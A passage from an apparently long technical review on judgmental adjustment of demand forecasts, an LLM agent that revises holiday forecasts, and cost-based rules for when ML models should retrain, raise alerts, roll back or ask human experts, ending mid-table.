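| Mean error, before and after | 29.1% → 39.6% | 46.9% → 26.6% |

Upward adjustments lowered the median error but raised the mean, because some planners overshot by a very large amount. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports an average improvement of 3.6 percentage points for upward and downward adjustments combined.

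They add that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments. Judging by the working paper's figures, this gain is for the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all the adjusted forecasts, it would be about nine points. A ban would have left planners unable to prepare for a promotion, and Fildes and Goodwin do not consider it realistic for most companies.

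Part of the difference between upward and downward adjustments arises because these studies measure error as a percentage of actual sales. A forecast of 150 when sales are 50 has an error of 200%, but a forecast of 50 when sales are 150 has an error of only 67%. Forecasts that are too high therefore count for more. The share of adjustments in the wrong direction does not have this problem, and it was also higher for upward adjustments, but by only six percentage points.

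The size of an adjustment was a better guide to whether its direction was right. The working paper divides adjustments at the median size for each company. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 55% of the smaller ones were in the right direction, little better than chance, compared with 74% of the larger ones. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin's explanation is that a large change takes courage, so planners make one only when they have good information, whereas many small changes are tweaks that show the planner has looked at the forecast.

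The researchers could not tell from the companies' records which reasons led to good adjustments. In a survey of 149 forecasters, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons, but none of the four companies in the study did so effectively. The researchers tested one possible explanation for the mistakes, that planners were right about an event and wrong only about the month. If so, few adjustments in the month after a mistake should be in the wrong direction, but 33% were, including 43% of the upward ones.

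### When a forecast answers a different question

The retailer's results looked far worse, with upward adjustments raising its average error from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that its planners were often deciding how much to stock rather than estimating likely sales. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. That can be a sensible amount to stock, but the retailer called it a forecast, and anyone who used it as one would expect too many sales.

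Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, studied this confusion in an experiment with 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. A service level is the probability of not running out of stock. It should affect how much a shop orders, but not how much it expects to sell. Participants still tended to forecast too much demand when the target service level was high, especially during promotions.

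An engineer who collects scenarios could run into the same problem. A marketer who gives 30% as the churn rate during a price war may mean the most likely rate or the worst one worth preparing for. The software would centre a prior on 30% in either case, so the engineer needs to ask which the marketer means.

### Results from six studies

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and analysed them all the same way. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, and large downward ones were the most useful.

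Companies vary widely around the average. Fahimnia and colleagues cite an earlier version of the analysis in which the figure for improved accuracy, apparently the share of products, ranged from 16.5% in one data set to 84.4% in another. A company therefore cannot assume its own planners are close to the average and has to measure them.

The usual argument for letting planners intervene is that they have information the software lacks. The pooled analysis also found weak evidence that planners were using such information. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or only weakly related to future sales. However, correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' systematic errors made the forecasts more accurate. A person's event knowledge can thus be useful even when their estimate is wrong, provided somebody has recorded enough of their earlier estimates to correct it.

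### Can a statistical model replace the planners?

If planners adjust forecasts mainly because a promotion is coming, a company could give the promotion dates to the software instead. Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, using almost three years of weekly data on 169 household products from one manufacturer. After they removed cases with zero sales or forecasts, 18,096 cases remained, 8% of them in promotion weeks.

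The manufacturer's software ignored promotions. In promotion weeks, its forecasts were typically about 30% below actual sales, while the planners' forecasts were about 16% above. So the planners had recognised a real problem but overcorrected for it.

The researchers then built a simple alternative that tracks the level of sales and adds an event variable for promotions. A promotion's effect can develop over several weeks, and the model learns this effect from the product's earlier promotions and updates it every week. The table shows average errors on data kept back for testing, measured in standard deviations of a product's weekly sales.

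| | Software | Planners | Promotion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion weeks | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Other weeks | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

In promotion weeks, the planners did worse than software that had no information about the promotions, and the model did better than both. A few extreme adjustments caused most of the loss in accuracy. Upward adjustments of up to about three standard deviations generally improved the forecasts, and most adjustments were in that range, but some were as large as ten.

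This can be consistent with the finding from the four companies that larger adjustments are better, because "larger" there meant above the median, and the manufacturers' median upward adjustment was only 20%. Together, the studies suggest that a large adjustment usually reflects real information, but that beyond some point the planner's estimate of the effect is too high to be useful.

Downward adjustments outside promotions worked well. Trapero and colleagues think the planners probably knew that a promotion had just ended and returned the forecast to its earlier level. The software would take some time to do so because it had treated the promotional sales as normal. If so, the planners had information that the software lacked, and they could use the earlier sales to judge how large the correction should be.

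The planners' forecasts still contained information that the promotion model lacked. Trapero and colleagues combined the two sets of forecasts, with different weights for moderate and other adjustments. They estimated the weights on 60% of the promotion cases and tested them on the rest, where the combination had the lowest error of all the methods. The planners' forecasts plausibly helped because the model's data showed only whether a promotion was running, while a planner might know that the discount was unusually deep. Their forecasts might add less to a model with more detail about each promotion.

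A simple average of the software's and the planner's forecasts can improve accuracy. In the invented example, this halves each of the planner's four adjustments and reduces the average error from 15 to 12.5. The forecast for the student discount gets worse, but the forecast for the second promotion improves by more. But Trapero and colleagues point out that planners may start making larger adjustments if they know that software will shrink them.

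### What draws forecasters away from the average effect

Company data show that planners misjudge promotions, but not how they make their forecasts. To study this, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal (2016) ran two experiments in which they controlled what the forecasters saw, reported in *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion events*.

In the first experiment, management students acted as forecasters for a company that supplies supermarkets. They were told that promotions raised sales by 50% on average. For each of 12 products, the screen showed 24 periods of sales, a forecast without the promotion, the result of one earlier promotion, and up to four comments. A comment might be that the company was spending twice the usual amount on the promotion, or had failed to get a celebrity endorsement. The researchers chose the comments at random, and nothing on the screen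 showed how much such factors affected sales, so the safest forecast was always an increase of 50%.

The 112 students in the analysis forecast a median sales increase of 30%, although before the experiment their median guess for a typical promotion had been 50%. Forecasts were about 3% higher when the earlier promotion had sold 10% more relative to its baseline. Students who saw four negative comments forecast about 10% lower sales than those who saw four positive ones. Rewards for accuracy made no significant difference.

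The researchers think the students settled on a number between the ordinary forecast and the sales in the earlier promotion. If the ordinary forecast is 200 and the earlier promotion sold 300, a student who chooses the midpoint will forecast 250, only 25% above the ordinary forecast.

The second experiment tested the two kinds of information separately on 30 executives. One group saw earlier promotions but no comments. Those promotions had raised sales by an average of 57.5%, and the executives forecast a mean increase of 43%, which was significantly below that average but not significantly below 50%. The other group saw comments but no earlier promotions, and again made higher forecasts when the comments were positive. When this group saw no comments, its mean forecast was 49%, although the median was 34%. These figures are rough because there were so few executives.

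The participants underestimated the effect of promotions, while planners in companies usually overestimate it. One reason may be that the 50% increase in the experiments was larger than the typical increase at the manufacturer Trapero and colleagues studied, which left less room to overestimate. Planners also have colleagues in sales and marketing who want high forecasts, a pressure that a gift voucher cannot reproduce. The participants may also have felt that the researchers did not want them to enter 50% twelve times. The experiments show that people will move away from a reliable average when they have a vivid example or a good story, both of which are common in marketing departments. They do not establish whether an expert will overestimate or underestimate.

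### Showing forecasters how the model works

Planners might interfere less with forecasts if they could see what the forecasts already included. Feddersen (2024) tested this online in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* with 230 people who worked, or hoped to work, in management or sales. They reviewed Prophet's 14-day forecasts for Walmart food products. One group saw only the forecast. Another also saw its components: the general level of sales, the yearly and weekly patterns, and the effects of events such as Memorial Day. A third group could also edit most of the components.

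| What participants saw | Forecasts they adjusted | Average error relative to Prophet's |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 86% | 1.07 |
| Components | 78% | 1.05 |
| Components they could edit | 62% | 1.08 |

People who saw the components made fewer adjustments, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. In all three groups, the adjusted forecasts were slightly worse on average than Prophet's. Editing a component was risky because moving one point in the weekly pattern changes every forecast for that day of the week. People who saw only the forecast were the most satisfied.

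Feddersen gave the participants no information that Prophet lacked and paid a bonus for improving on its forecasts, so most adjustments were bound to fail. The experiment therefore tests whether people can leave a good forecast alone, not how they use event knowledge. An event component might do more good in a real company. A planner who can see that the forecast already includes 38 units for the student discount is less likely to add another 30.

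Participants did considerably improve one forecast, which was visibly too low. A simpler method would have been more accurate than Prophet on that product. People can evidently spot a poor forecast without knowing about any event. The same may have happened at the retailer in the four-company study, where the software was less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales. A positive forecast value added is therefore weak evidence that planners know something about events, unless the software was already good.

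### When an expert's estimate is worth using

An expert's adjustment is most useful when the expert knows something the model does not and can judge how large its effect will be. Knowledge of the product itself seems to matter. Feddersen describes a 1988 study by Edmundson and colleagues in which people who knew the product forecast significantly better, but people who knew only the industry did not.

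The ability to judge the size of an event's effect is less common than the ability to say when it will happen, but a company can often do without it. In the French electricity study, the model quickly learned the lockdown's effect when given only a date. The promotion model at the manufacturer that Trapero and colleagues studied also needed only dates. For an event that has happened before, it seems best to ask people when it will happen and take the usual size of its effect from the records.

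When a price war happens for the first time, the engineer has to ask for a numerical estimate of its effect. The engineer could ask for the average effect of similar events before mentioning any details of this one, and make the prior wide enough to allow for the errors described above. Asking for a reason also helps. Feddersen cites a 2000 experiment by Goodwin in which people made fewer harmful adjustments, and kept the useful ones, when they had to request an adjustment explicitly or give a reason for it.

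### A language model in the planner's role

Language models can read a holiday calendar or a campaign plan, so they could do some of this work. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the travel company Trip.com in which a language model revises forecasts from TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model.

The language model works on a table that holds past sales, the original forecast and an editable copy of that forecast. It can change only the copy, either by multiplying, adding to or limiting the values over a range of dates, or by replacing the values on particular days. It must give evidence and a confidence level for each change. The software rejects changes outside the forecast period and can reject duplicate or conflicting ones. When several events fall within the period, a separate reasoning step handles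 each one and sends its proposal back to the main table.

These rules make the revisions easy to check and undo, but do not ensure that they are accurate. The software can check that a multiplier of 0.6 applies to permitted dates, but not whether 0.6 is the right number.

Liao and colleagues tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The first test covered 23 days, including the Spring Festival of February 2026. During the holiday, the system's average error was 33%, compared with 156% for Prophet, which had the holiday dates, and 263% for TimesFM alone. The second test covered 126 days and four holidays. The table shows average errors on an arbitrary scale, and the last row is calculated from the others.

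| Period | Language model with TimesFM | Prophet | TimesFM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 28 | 241 | 304 |
| Spring Festival | 89 | 509 | 743 |
| Qingming Festival | 169 | 199 | 324 |
| Labour Day | 59 | 188 | 516 |
| All 126 days | 186 | 183 | 260 |
| The 106 days outside the holidays | 205 | 153 | 204 |

The language model greatly improved the holiday forecasts but barely changed those for other days, so TimesFM's errors on those days remained. As a result, it was no more accurate than Prophet over the whole period by this measure, although its average percentage error was lower (19% against 27%). Planners in the four-company study might also have benefited from leaving the forecasts for ordinary days almost unchanged.

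The revision records show that the system took its Spring Festival numbers day by day from sales during the previous year's festival, and in the longer test scaled them to the new level of sales. This is a good method, but a short program with a lunar calendar could do the same, and Liao and colleagues did not compare the system with such a program or with human planners.

The language model is unlikely to have seen the outcomes in training, because they date from January to May 2026, the ticket data came from an industry partner, and the recorded revisions rely on earlier sales. However, the description of the system does not name the model, so nobody can compare these dates with its training cutoff. The test periods also come from a series that already contained the outcomes, so a test on future dates would be more convincing.

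The system also keeps notes on its past errors. In a test over three ordinary weeks, these notes slightly increased the error in the second week, from 172 to 176, but reduced it in the third, from 93 to 60. Two comparisons are too few to show that the system learns from experience.

The four holidays were the easy case because they had all happened before. The system's instructions rank measured effects from earlier forecasts as the strongest evidence and the user's statements as the weakest. A revision based only on the user's statements gets a confidence of 0.3. This is sensible for regular holidays, given how often planners overshoot. But before the shop's first student discount, the marketing department's statement would be the only evidence.

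### Using a stated effect and supplying one

The benchmark *Context is Key*, which Williams, Ashok and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers more kinds of event. It has 71 forecasting tasks from seven fields, and each task includes a text with information needed for a good forecast. In the original results, the best language models used the text to beat methods given only the numbers, but they also made some very large errors. The designers took precautions, such as altering some of the series, to make memorised data less useful.

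The text in these tasks sometimes gives the size of the effect. One task states that a heat wave will raise electricity use to several times its usual level for two hours. To succeed, a model must interpret the statement and apply it to the right hours, which earlier forecasting models could not do. Success does not show that the model could have estimated the heat wave's effect without being given it. Such a model could turn a marketer's sentence about the student discount into a forecast, but the forecast would include any error in the marketer's estimate.

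Other researchers have asked language models for the estimates. In *AutoElicit* (2024), Capstick and colleagues asked a language model for priors on the effects of a predictive model's inputs. When few labels were available, these priors gave substantially lower errors than vague priors. For a model that detects urinary infections from sensors in the homes of people with dementia, the researchers estimated that the priors saved more than six months of labelling.

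Riegler and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for priors about heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three gave the right direction for every relationship, but their more specific priors were often overconfident. A shop that uses such priors should probably widen them, as it would widen priors from an overconfident expert.

Both studies concern lasting relationships that many publications describe, such as the higher risk of heart disease in men. A language model's training data probably covers these relationships, which is an advantage for this purpose. The data is much less likely to cover how one shop's customers will respond to a rival's offer next month.

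### Judging a classifier is a different task

Someone who forecasts sales well may still be unable to tell whether a classifier has become wrong. Suppose a marketer correctly predicts that the shop's own campaign will raise total churn to 7%. This prediction is more accurate than assuming churn will stay at last month's figure, but the churn model already predicts the same rise. If the shop raised the model's probabilities because of the marketer's prediction, it would count the campaign twice.

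To judge the model, the marketer has to know whether young customers now leave more often than young customers did before. Planners rarely need to know whether a rise in sales comes from new customers or from changed behaviour, because they forecast a single total. Their record of getting the direction right in 55% to 79% of cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a marketer would be right about P(Y|X).

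The marketer would also have less practice than planners, who see the results of their adjustments every week or month and still make the same mistakes. A churn label arrives weeks after the alarm, when few people will remember what they said at the time. The bias may even be in the other direction, since an optimistic marketer who expects too much from the shop's own promotions might expect too little damage from a rival's.

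The shop could still use the planners' scoring method. After each alarm, the marketer would write down a claim, such as "young customers now leave at 30%", before anyone sees the labels. Once the labels arrive, the shop would check whether the claim or the unchanged model was closer to the true rate. After a few dozen alarms, it would have its own estimate of how much the marketer's knowledge adds.

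## When should a system update itself, and when should it ask?

Once the shop knows roughly how often its marketer is right, it can work out whether the marketer's opinion is worth waiting for. A faulty model keeps making errors while the shop waits for an answer. Retraining without asking avoids the wait, but it costs money and can replace a good model with a worse one.

### The costs of retraining and of waiting

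Suppose a monitor has raised an alarm, and p is the probability of a real shift, meaning a change that has made the model wrong. The shop can retrain the model or keep it, at these costs:

| | No real shift | Real shift |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | C | R |
| Keep the model | 0 | B |

C covers computing, engineers' time and the risk that the new version is worse. B is the damage a stale model does until somebody replaces it. R is the cost of retraining a model that needed it, plus the damage from the old model's errors before the new one takes over.

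On average, retraining costs (1 − p)C + pR and keeping the model costs pB. Retraining is therefore cheaper when

pB > (1 − p)C + pR,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C / (B + C − R).

This assumes that B is larger than R. If it is not, retraining never pays.

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives the simpler threshold C/B. Katz names R as a separate cost but leaves it out of the inequality, so this threshold is exact only when R equals C. If C is $1,000 and B is $5,000, the simpler threshold is 20%. If R is $2,000 because the new model takes several days to deploy, the full rule gives 25%.

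In Katz's worked example, C is around $1,000, which covers four hours of an engineer's time at $150 an hour and an allowance for the risk of a faulty release. Stale forecasts cost $500 a day. Katz concludes that retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days, which is right if the shift is certain. If p is only 20%, the threshold rises to ten days.

Such figures are rough, so Katz suggests halving and doubling them to see whether the decision changes. Ten days of stale forecasts cost $5,000, which gives the threshold of 20%. If the true cost is half that, the threshold rises to 40%, and if it is double, the threshold falls to 10%. A shop whose p is close to 20% would probably gain more from a better estimate of this cost than from a more sensitive monitor.

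Knowing how long an event will last also changes the costs. Suppose a rival's sale ends after a week. A stale model can then do at most $3,500 of damage. A shop that retrains for the sale will have to retrain again afterwards, so R is $2,000. The full rule gives a threshold of 40%, while C/B gives 29%. Katz writes that nobody has to know in advance whether a shift is temporary, because the evidence for the shift fades when it ends, but the shop may already have retrained by then.

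### When a question pays

The next figures are an illustration. C and R are $1,000, B is $5,000 and p is 20%, so retraining and keeping the model both cost $1,000 on average. A question to an expert costs $100. If the expert is never wrong, the shop pays for the question and retrains only in the 20% of cases that need it:

100 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 300.

Now suppose the expert errs a fifth of the time, whether or not the shift is real. After a real shift, the shop retrains for $1,000 in 80% of cases and wrongly keeps the model, at a cost of $5,000, in the other 20%. When there is no shift, it pays for an unnecessary retraining in 20% of cases. The average cost is

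100 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 5,000) + 0.8 × (0.2 × 1,000) = 620.

Asking is still much cheaper than not asking, but the advantage disappears if the expert is right less than about 56% of the time. The manufacturers' demand planners got the direction of their smaller upward adjustments right 55% of the time. An expert who judged shifts no more accurately than that would not be worth the $100. The calculation also assumes that the expert has information that the monitor lacks.

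The table shows the average cost in dollars for other values of p, if the shop always follows the expert's answer.

| Probability of a real shift | Retrain | Keep the model | Ask a faultless expert | Ask an expert who errs a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 250 | 150 | 380 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 620 |
| 60% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 700 | 1,260 |

When p is 5% or 60%, the fallible expert is not worth asking, because neither answer should change the decision. If p is 5% and the expert reports a shift, p rises only to 17%, still below the threshold. If p is 60% and the expert reports no shift, p falls only to 27%, and the shop should still retrain. With these costs, the fallible expert is worth asking when p is between about 9% and 44%, and the faultless expert when p is between 2.5% and 90%.

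Asking costs more when the answer is slow. Suppose the $5,000 of damage builds up at $500 a day. At p = 20%, each day of waiting for the faultless expert adds 0.2 × 500 = $100 to the expected cost, so asking saves money only if the answer comes within seven days. For the fallible expert, each day adds $80, because delay matters only when the shift is real and the expert recognises it. The limit is then a little under five days. If the same damage built up in two days, as it might with payment fraud, the limits would be about 34 hours for the faultless expert and 23 hours for the fallible one.

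The shop can shorten the delay by training a new model while it waits and deploying it only if the expert confirms the shift. This makes sense when computing is a small part of C.

### Event calendars

The probability of a shift depends partly on what the shop knew before the alarm. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before it × Bayes factor.

Suppose the data that trigger an alarm are five times as likely if a shift has happened as if it hasn't. In an ordinary week, the shop might give a shift a prior probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The alarm raises the odds to 5 to 99, a probability of about 5%. In the week of a rival's launch, the prior might be 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The same alarm raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%.

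With a threshold of 20%, the shop should retrain in the launch week but not in the ordinary one. To reach that threshold, it would need evidence of about 25 to one in the ordinary week and just over two to one in the launch week. The week also affects whether the shop should ask the expert who errs a fifth of the time. Asking is worth $100 in the launch week, when the probability is 36%, but not in the ordinary week, when it is 5%.

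Katz recommends raising the prior around product launches, price changes, policy changes and calendar events, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods. Experts need to supply only the dates, and a company can estimate the prior from its own records. If 2 of the last 20 launches by rivals made the model wrong, 10% is a reasonable but uncertain starting prior.

Knowing about a harmless event can keep a system from mistaking its effects for a harmful shift. An influx of young customers might normally be five times as likely after a harmful shift as without one. During the shop's student discount, the influx is expected in either case, so a 10% prior probability of a harmful shift stays at 10%. The discount wouldn't explain a simultaneous rise in missing values, which would still need investigation.

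### Spending a limited number of retrainings

Many companies can afford only a few retrainings a year, so retraining now may rule out retraining later. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) look for the schedule with the lowest total cost of errors and retraining. They define α as the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. If a retraining costs $1,000 and a shop makes 10,000 predictions a month, losing $1 on each wrong one, α is 0.1.

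The best schedule over T periods provably contains at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the most that one further period of training data can change the error rate. For a year of monthly decisions with L at half a percentage point, the limit is seven retrainings. If α were 1, the limit would be below zero, so the best schedule would include no retraining. The bound is loose, so it is mainly useful for ruling retraining out.

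Regol and colleagues found that drift detectors work well when retraining is cheap but trigger it far too often when it is expensive, because a detector's threshold doesn't depend on the cost of retraining. Their method forecasts the accuracy of models not yet trained, and it outperformed existing methods on seven data sets.

*RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) limits the average resources used for updates by keeping a running debt. At every step, it adds the resources used by any update and subtracts an allowance. The larger the debt, the larger the expected benefit must be before the next update. Suppose an update uses 1 unit of resources and the allowance is 0.1 per step. The required benefit starts at 0.4, rises to 1.3 after an update, and takes nine steps without updates to return to 0.4. The method was more accurate than four simpler policies on four data sets, but it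 requires the model's losses at every step, which a shop waiting for churn labels does not have.

A fixed schedule is harder to beat than one might expect from these methods. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies in 3,933 simulated runs: retraining at regular intervals, when the error rate passed a threshold, and when ADWIN detected a change. Each run allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and a new model took effect only after a delay.

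When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, retraining on a regular schedule gave the highest accuracy after both sudden and gradual drift, by roughly 9 to 16 percentage points on simulated data and up to 27 on network-intrusion data. The error-threshold policy had usually used most of its allowed retrainings on noise before the drift began. ADWIN failed to detect gradual drift and often left retrainings unused. These two reactive policies did better than the schedule only when old conditions kept returning.

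Delays can also keep a system from using all the retrainings it is allowed. If retraining is due every 500 steps but each new model arrives after a delay of 520, the system is still waiting for the previous model when the next retraining is due, so it misses every second one.

In a second set of runs, the model also learned a little from each new case, and none of the policies made a practically important difference. This result applies to a simple linear model whose labels arrive immediately. Dasari's policies also had no event calendar, whereas a team that expected a rival's launch could have saved some of its retrainings for it.

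### Retraining, alerting and rolling back

So far, the choice has been between retraining the model and keeping it, with the option of asking a person. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) adds two responses. The system can raise an alert and continue with the current model, or it can roll back to an earlier version.

The system retrains only if three conditions, called gates, hold together:

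- a drift detector has signalled a change;
- labels are available for at least 70% of the cases in the new training window;
- the current model's accuracy has fallen by at least a set amount since before the change.

The system raises an alert if the detector has signalled but either of the other gates fails, or if accuracy or data quality has slipped slightly without a signal from the detector. An alert makes the system more sensitive to further problems for a while, and retraining can follow if the missing labels arrive.

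A new model then goes through a canary release, a trial on a small share of live cases before it replaces the old one. The new model handles 20% of cases until 300 of them have labels. It then handles all cases until 600 more have labels, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison.

The final decision uses only the cases that exactly one of the two models got right:

z = (cases only the new model got right − cases only the old model got right) / √(all such cases).

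The new model stays if z is at least 1. For example, if only the new model was right in 55 cases and only the old one in 45, z = (55 − 45)/√(55 + 45) = 1, so the new model just passes. This standard is lenient, since a model no better than the old one would pass about 16% of the time.

How long the system waits to retrain after a rollback depends on the cause. If the new model is clearly less accurate than the old one, or worse than always predicting the most common outcome, the system does not retrain for 1,500 cases unless accuracy collapses. If the cause is data corruption, it does not retrain for 5,000 cases or until it sees 200 clean cases in a row, whichever comes first, even if accuracy collapses.

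When labels arrive 800 cases late, the system needs about 2,700 cases to collect training labels and another 3,700 for the two canary stages. A change that reverses within those 6,400 cases will be over before the new model is fully in place.

### How the cautious system performed

Sadeghian and colleagues tested the system on 13 data streams, eight real and five to which they had added drift or faults. Twelve of the 13 came from only five original data sets. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. The penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for a retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20% of it.

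The system was compared with six alternatives. The three simplest were never responding, retraining on a fixed schedule, and retraining whenever ADWIN signalled a change. The fourth only raised alerts, and the fifth added canary releases and rollbacks to ADWIN. The sixth, a cost-aware policy, retrained if the estimated loss of accuracy, multiplied by the expected time until the next alarm, exceeded the cost of retraining.

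When the penalty for retraining was as low as that for one wrong prediction, either scheduled or ADWIN-triggered retraining scored best or tied for best on every stream. The full system beat ADWIN-triggered retraining on only three streams. It did worst where conditions kept reverting to an earlier state. On one such stream, with about 2,250 cases between reversals, it scored lower than doing nothing in 25 of 30 runs.

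On four of the 13 streams, the cautious system beat never responding, scheduled retraining and ADWIN-triggered retraining when a retraining cost many times as much as a wrong prediction, up to a limit. The minimum ratio was between 41 and 237, depending on the stream, and the maximum was between roughly 960 and 1,980. If a retraining costs $1,000 and a wrong prediction costs $5, the ratio is 200, which is within the range for three of the four streams.

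The cost-aware policy was a stronger baseline. It outperformed the full system on 10 of the 13 streams at prices of up to 10 wrong predictions. At a price of 1,000, the full system did better on five streams and clearly worse on seven. Including the price in the decision, as Katz recommends, therefore often helped more than the additional checks.

Canary releases did surprisingly badly. When Sadeghian and colleagues removed them, with the penalty set at one wrong prediction, the score rose on 11 streams, fell on one and stayed the same on the stream where the system never retrained. Removing them also removed rollbacks, which are possible only during a canary release. The canary releases had been rejecting many models that would have been useful. With 600 labels, a canary release can reliably detect only differences of about 2 to 3 percentage points or more, and detecting a one-point improvement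 would take thousands of labels.

Canary releases may still be useful for a bank, where one faulty model could approve thousands of bad loans. The test treated every error as equally serious and retraining as nearly free, and the result may reverse when retraining is expensive. However, the canary trials did not clearly prevent large temporary losses of accuracy. Adding them to ADWIN-triggered retraining reduced the worst fall in accuracy on only 6 of the 13 streams.

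Rollbacks also failed in the case they were meant for. On a stream with subtle data corruption, the system rolled back in most runs but scored about 25,800 points below ADWIN-triggered retraining, a gap equal to nearly 5% of the stream's 539,000 cases. It had trained its models on fewer labels, and discarding older data brought no benefit because the true relationship between inputs and outcomes had not changed.

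The different bans on retraining made no measurable difference on the stream designed to test them. The researchers then built another stream, in which real drift began soon after corruption ended. In all 30 runs, a single long ban was still in force when the drift began, while early release had ended the ban in time. Accuracy was 67% with early release and 62% without. This shows that early release can help, but the researchers had chosen the timing to suit it.

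### Who answers the alerts

No one answers the alerts in these experiments. The software records each alert, applies a penalty 5% as large as the one for retraining, and continues. The policy that only raises alerts therefore makes the same predictions as the one that never responds, and always scores the same or slightly lower.

The test counts an expert's time against asking but leaves out anything the expert might know. Many alerts occur when the detector has signalled a change and labels are still scarce, which is when a marketer's knowledge of a rival's launch would be most useful. The system raised about 3 to 20 alerts for every retraining, depending on the kind of stream, so answering them all would take considerable work. Sadeghian and colleagues advise keeping a person in the escalation path in areas such as credit and healthcare, because an automatic rollback can restore a model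 with known faults.

*MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (Hu, Rombouts and Wilms, 2025) comes closer to including a person. It used demand data from Stuart, a company that arranges deliveries in London. Each evening, a model forecast demand in 32 areas for every quarter-hour of the next day. A statistical test compared the latest forecast errors with those since the last detected change and sent an engineer an alert if they differed.

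The engineer was supposed to decide whether to retrain, using both the alert and outside knowledge. In the test, which replayed data from 2019 to 2021, a fixed rule replaced the engineer and approved retraining if the error was above a set limit. The models also retrained on bank holidays, at the start of major school holidays and for the Wimbledon tennis tournament, dates the researchers had chosen after talking to people in the industry.

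| Policy | Average error | Engineer's hours per month |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 42.4% | 0.1 |
| Retrain every six months | 30.5% | 0.3 |
| Retrain when the error exceeds 30% | 28.6% | 13.2 |
| Repeat last week's demand, with no model | 28.3% | 0 |
| Statistical alerts and event dates | 25.4% | 12.0 |
| Retrain every day | 23.0% | 49.0 |

The alerts and event dates gave a good compromise between accuracy and work, but the comparison does not show how much the dates contributed. They may have helped little on the day an event began, because a model that retrains at the start of Wimbledon learns from the previous 180 days, which contain no Wimbledon matches. This model also had no event variable for those matches.

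The hours are also estimates, based on Hu and colleagues' assumption that checking an alert takes one minute and testing a retrained model takes three. All 49 hours for daily retraining come from those tests, and the computing costs about $93 a month. A company that could automate the tests safely would do better to retrain every day, at least for a market of this size.

### Asking for labels before acting

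Another system asks people for labels before it chooses a response. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, call it Drift2Act. It estimates the probability of each of several kinds of drift from changes in the inputs, the model's confidence and any labels that have arrived. Because such signals can mislead, it also requests labels for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper limit for the current error rate:

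upper limit = error rate in the sample + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / 2n ).

Here n is the number of labels and δ is the accepted risk that the true error rate is above the upper limit. If the upper limit is below a target, such as 20%, the system may continue, recalibrate or make other small adjustments. Otherwise, it passes cases to a fallback, such as a human reviewer, and schedules a rollback or retraining. Passing cases on reduces the harm from delay, because the suspect model stops making decisions while the system prepares the rollback or retraining.

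In a test on tissue images from several hospitals, the error rate exceeded 20% in 46 time steps when the system only raised alarms and in 9 when it retrained on a schedule. With Drift2Act, the error rate exceeded 20% in 7 time steps without the label check and in none with it. The check raised Drift2Act's total cost from 18.7 to 24.6 units, still well below the 41.5 units for scheduled retraining.

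With δ at 5%, the formula requires a sample of about 175 labels to certify an error rate below 20% even if the model gets every one right, and about 850 if it gets 10% wrong. At the study's price of 0.05 units per label, 850 labels would cost 42.5 units. The reported total of 24.6 units is therefore plausible only if the model made very few errors in the samples.

The labels also came from the data set, 50 steps late, so the upper limit describes how the model performed at that earlier point. For the shop's churn model, it would describe customers from weeks ago. Drift2Act starts each step with fixed probabilities that one kind of drift will follow another. To help with the delay, a company could use an event calendar to raise the probability of concept drift when a rival's campaign is due.

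None of the three systems was tested with real people, and the tests put very different prices on human work.

| System | What it needs from people | Price relative to one retraining | Who responded in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain-Alert-Rollback | Attention to an alert | 5% | Nobody |
| Delivery-platform monitor | A decision on retraining | About a third | A fixed rule and a list of dates |
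| Drift2Act | Labels, and decisions on cases the model passes on | 0.4% per label, 2.5% per step of passing cases on | Stored labels; the error rate left out cases passed on |

Whether asking can save money depends largely on these prices. Compared with retraining after every alert, asking saves money only if the share of false alerts is greater than the cost of a question divided by the cost of retraining, even if the answers are always correct. At the delivery platform's prices, more than a third of the alerts would have to be false. If a question cost 5% as much as retraining, slightly more than 5% would be enough.

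## How do people oversee model updates in practice?

In a company, unlike in those tests, a person receives the alerts, and the outcome depends on what that person knows and is allowed to do.

### How people and software divide the work

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources: 37 academic papers and 57 other documents, such as preprints and vendors' websites. It excludes methods run only on benchmarks, so it covers monitoring that practitioners built or used. It divides monitoring into six stages.

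| Stage | Typical task | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
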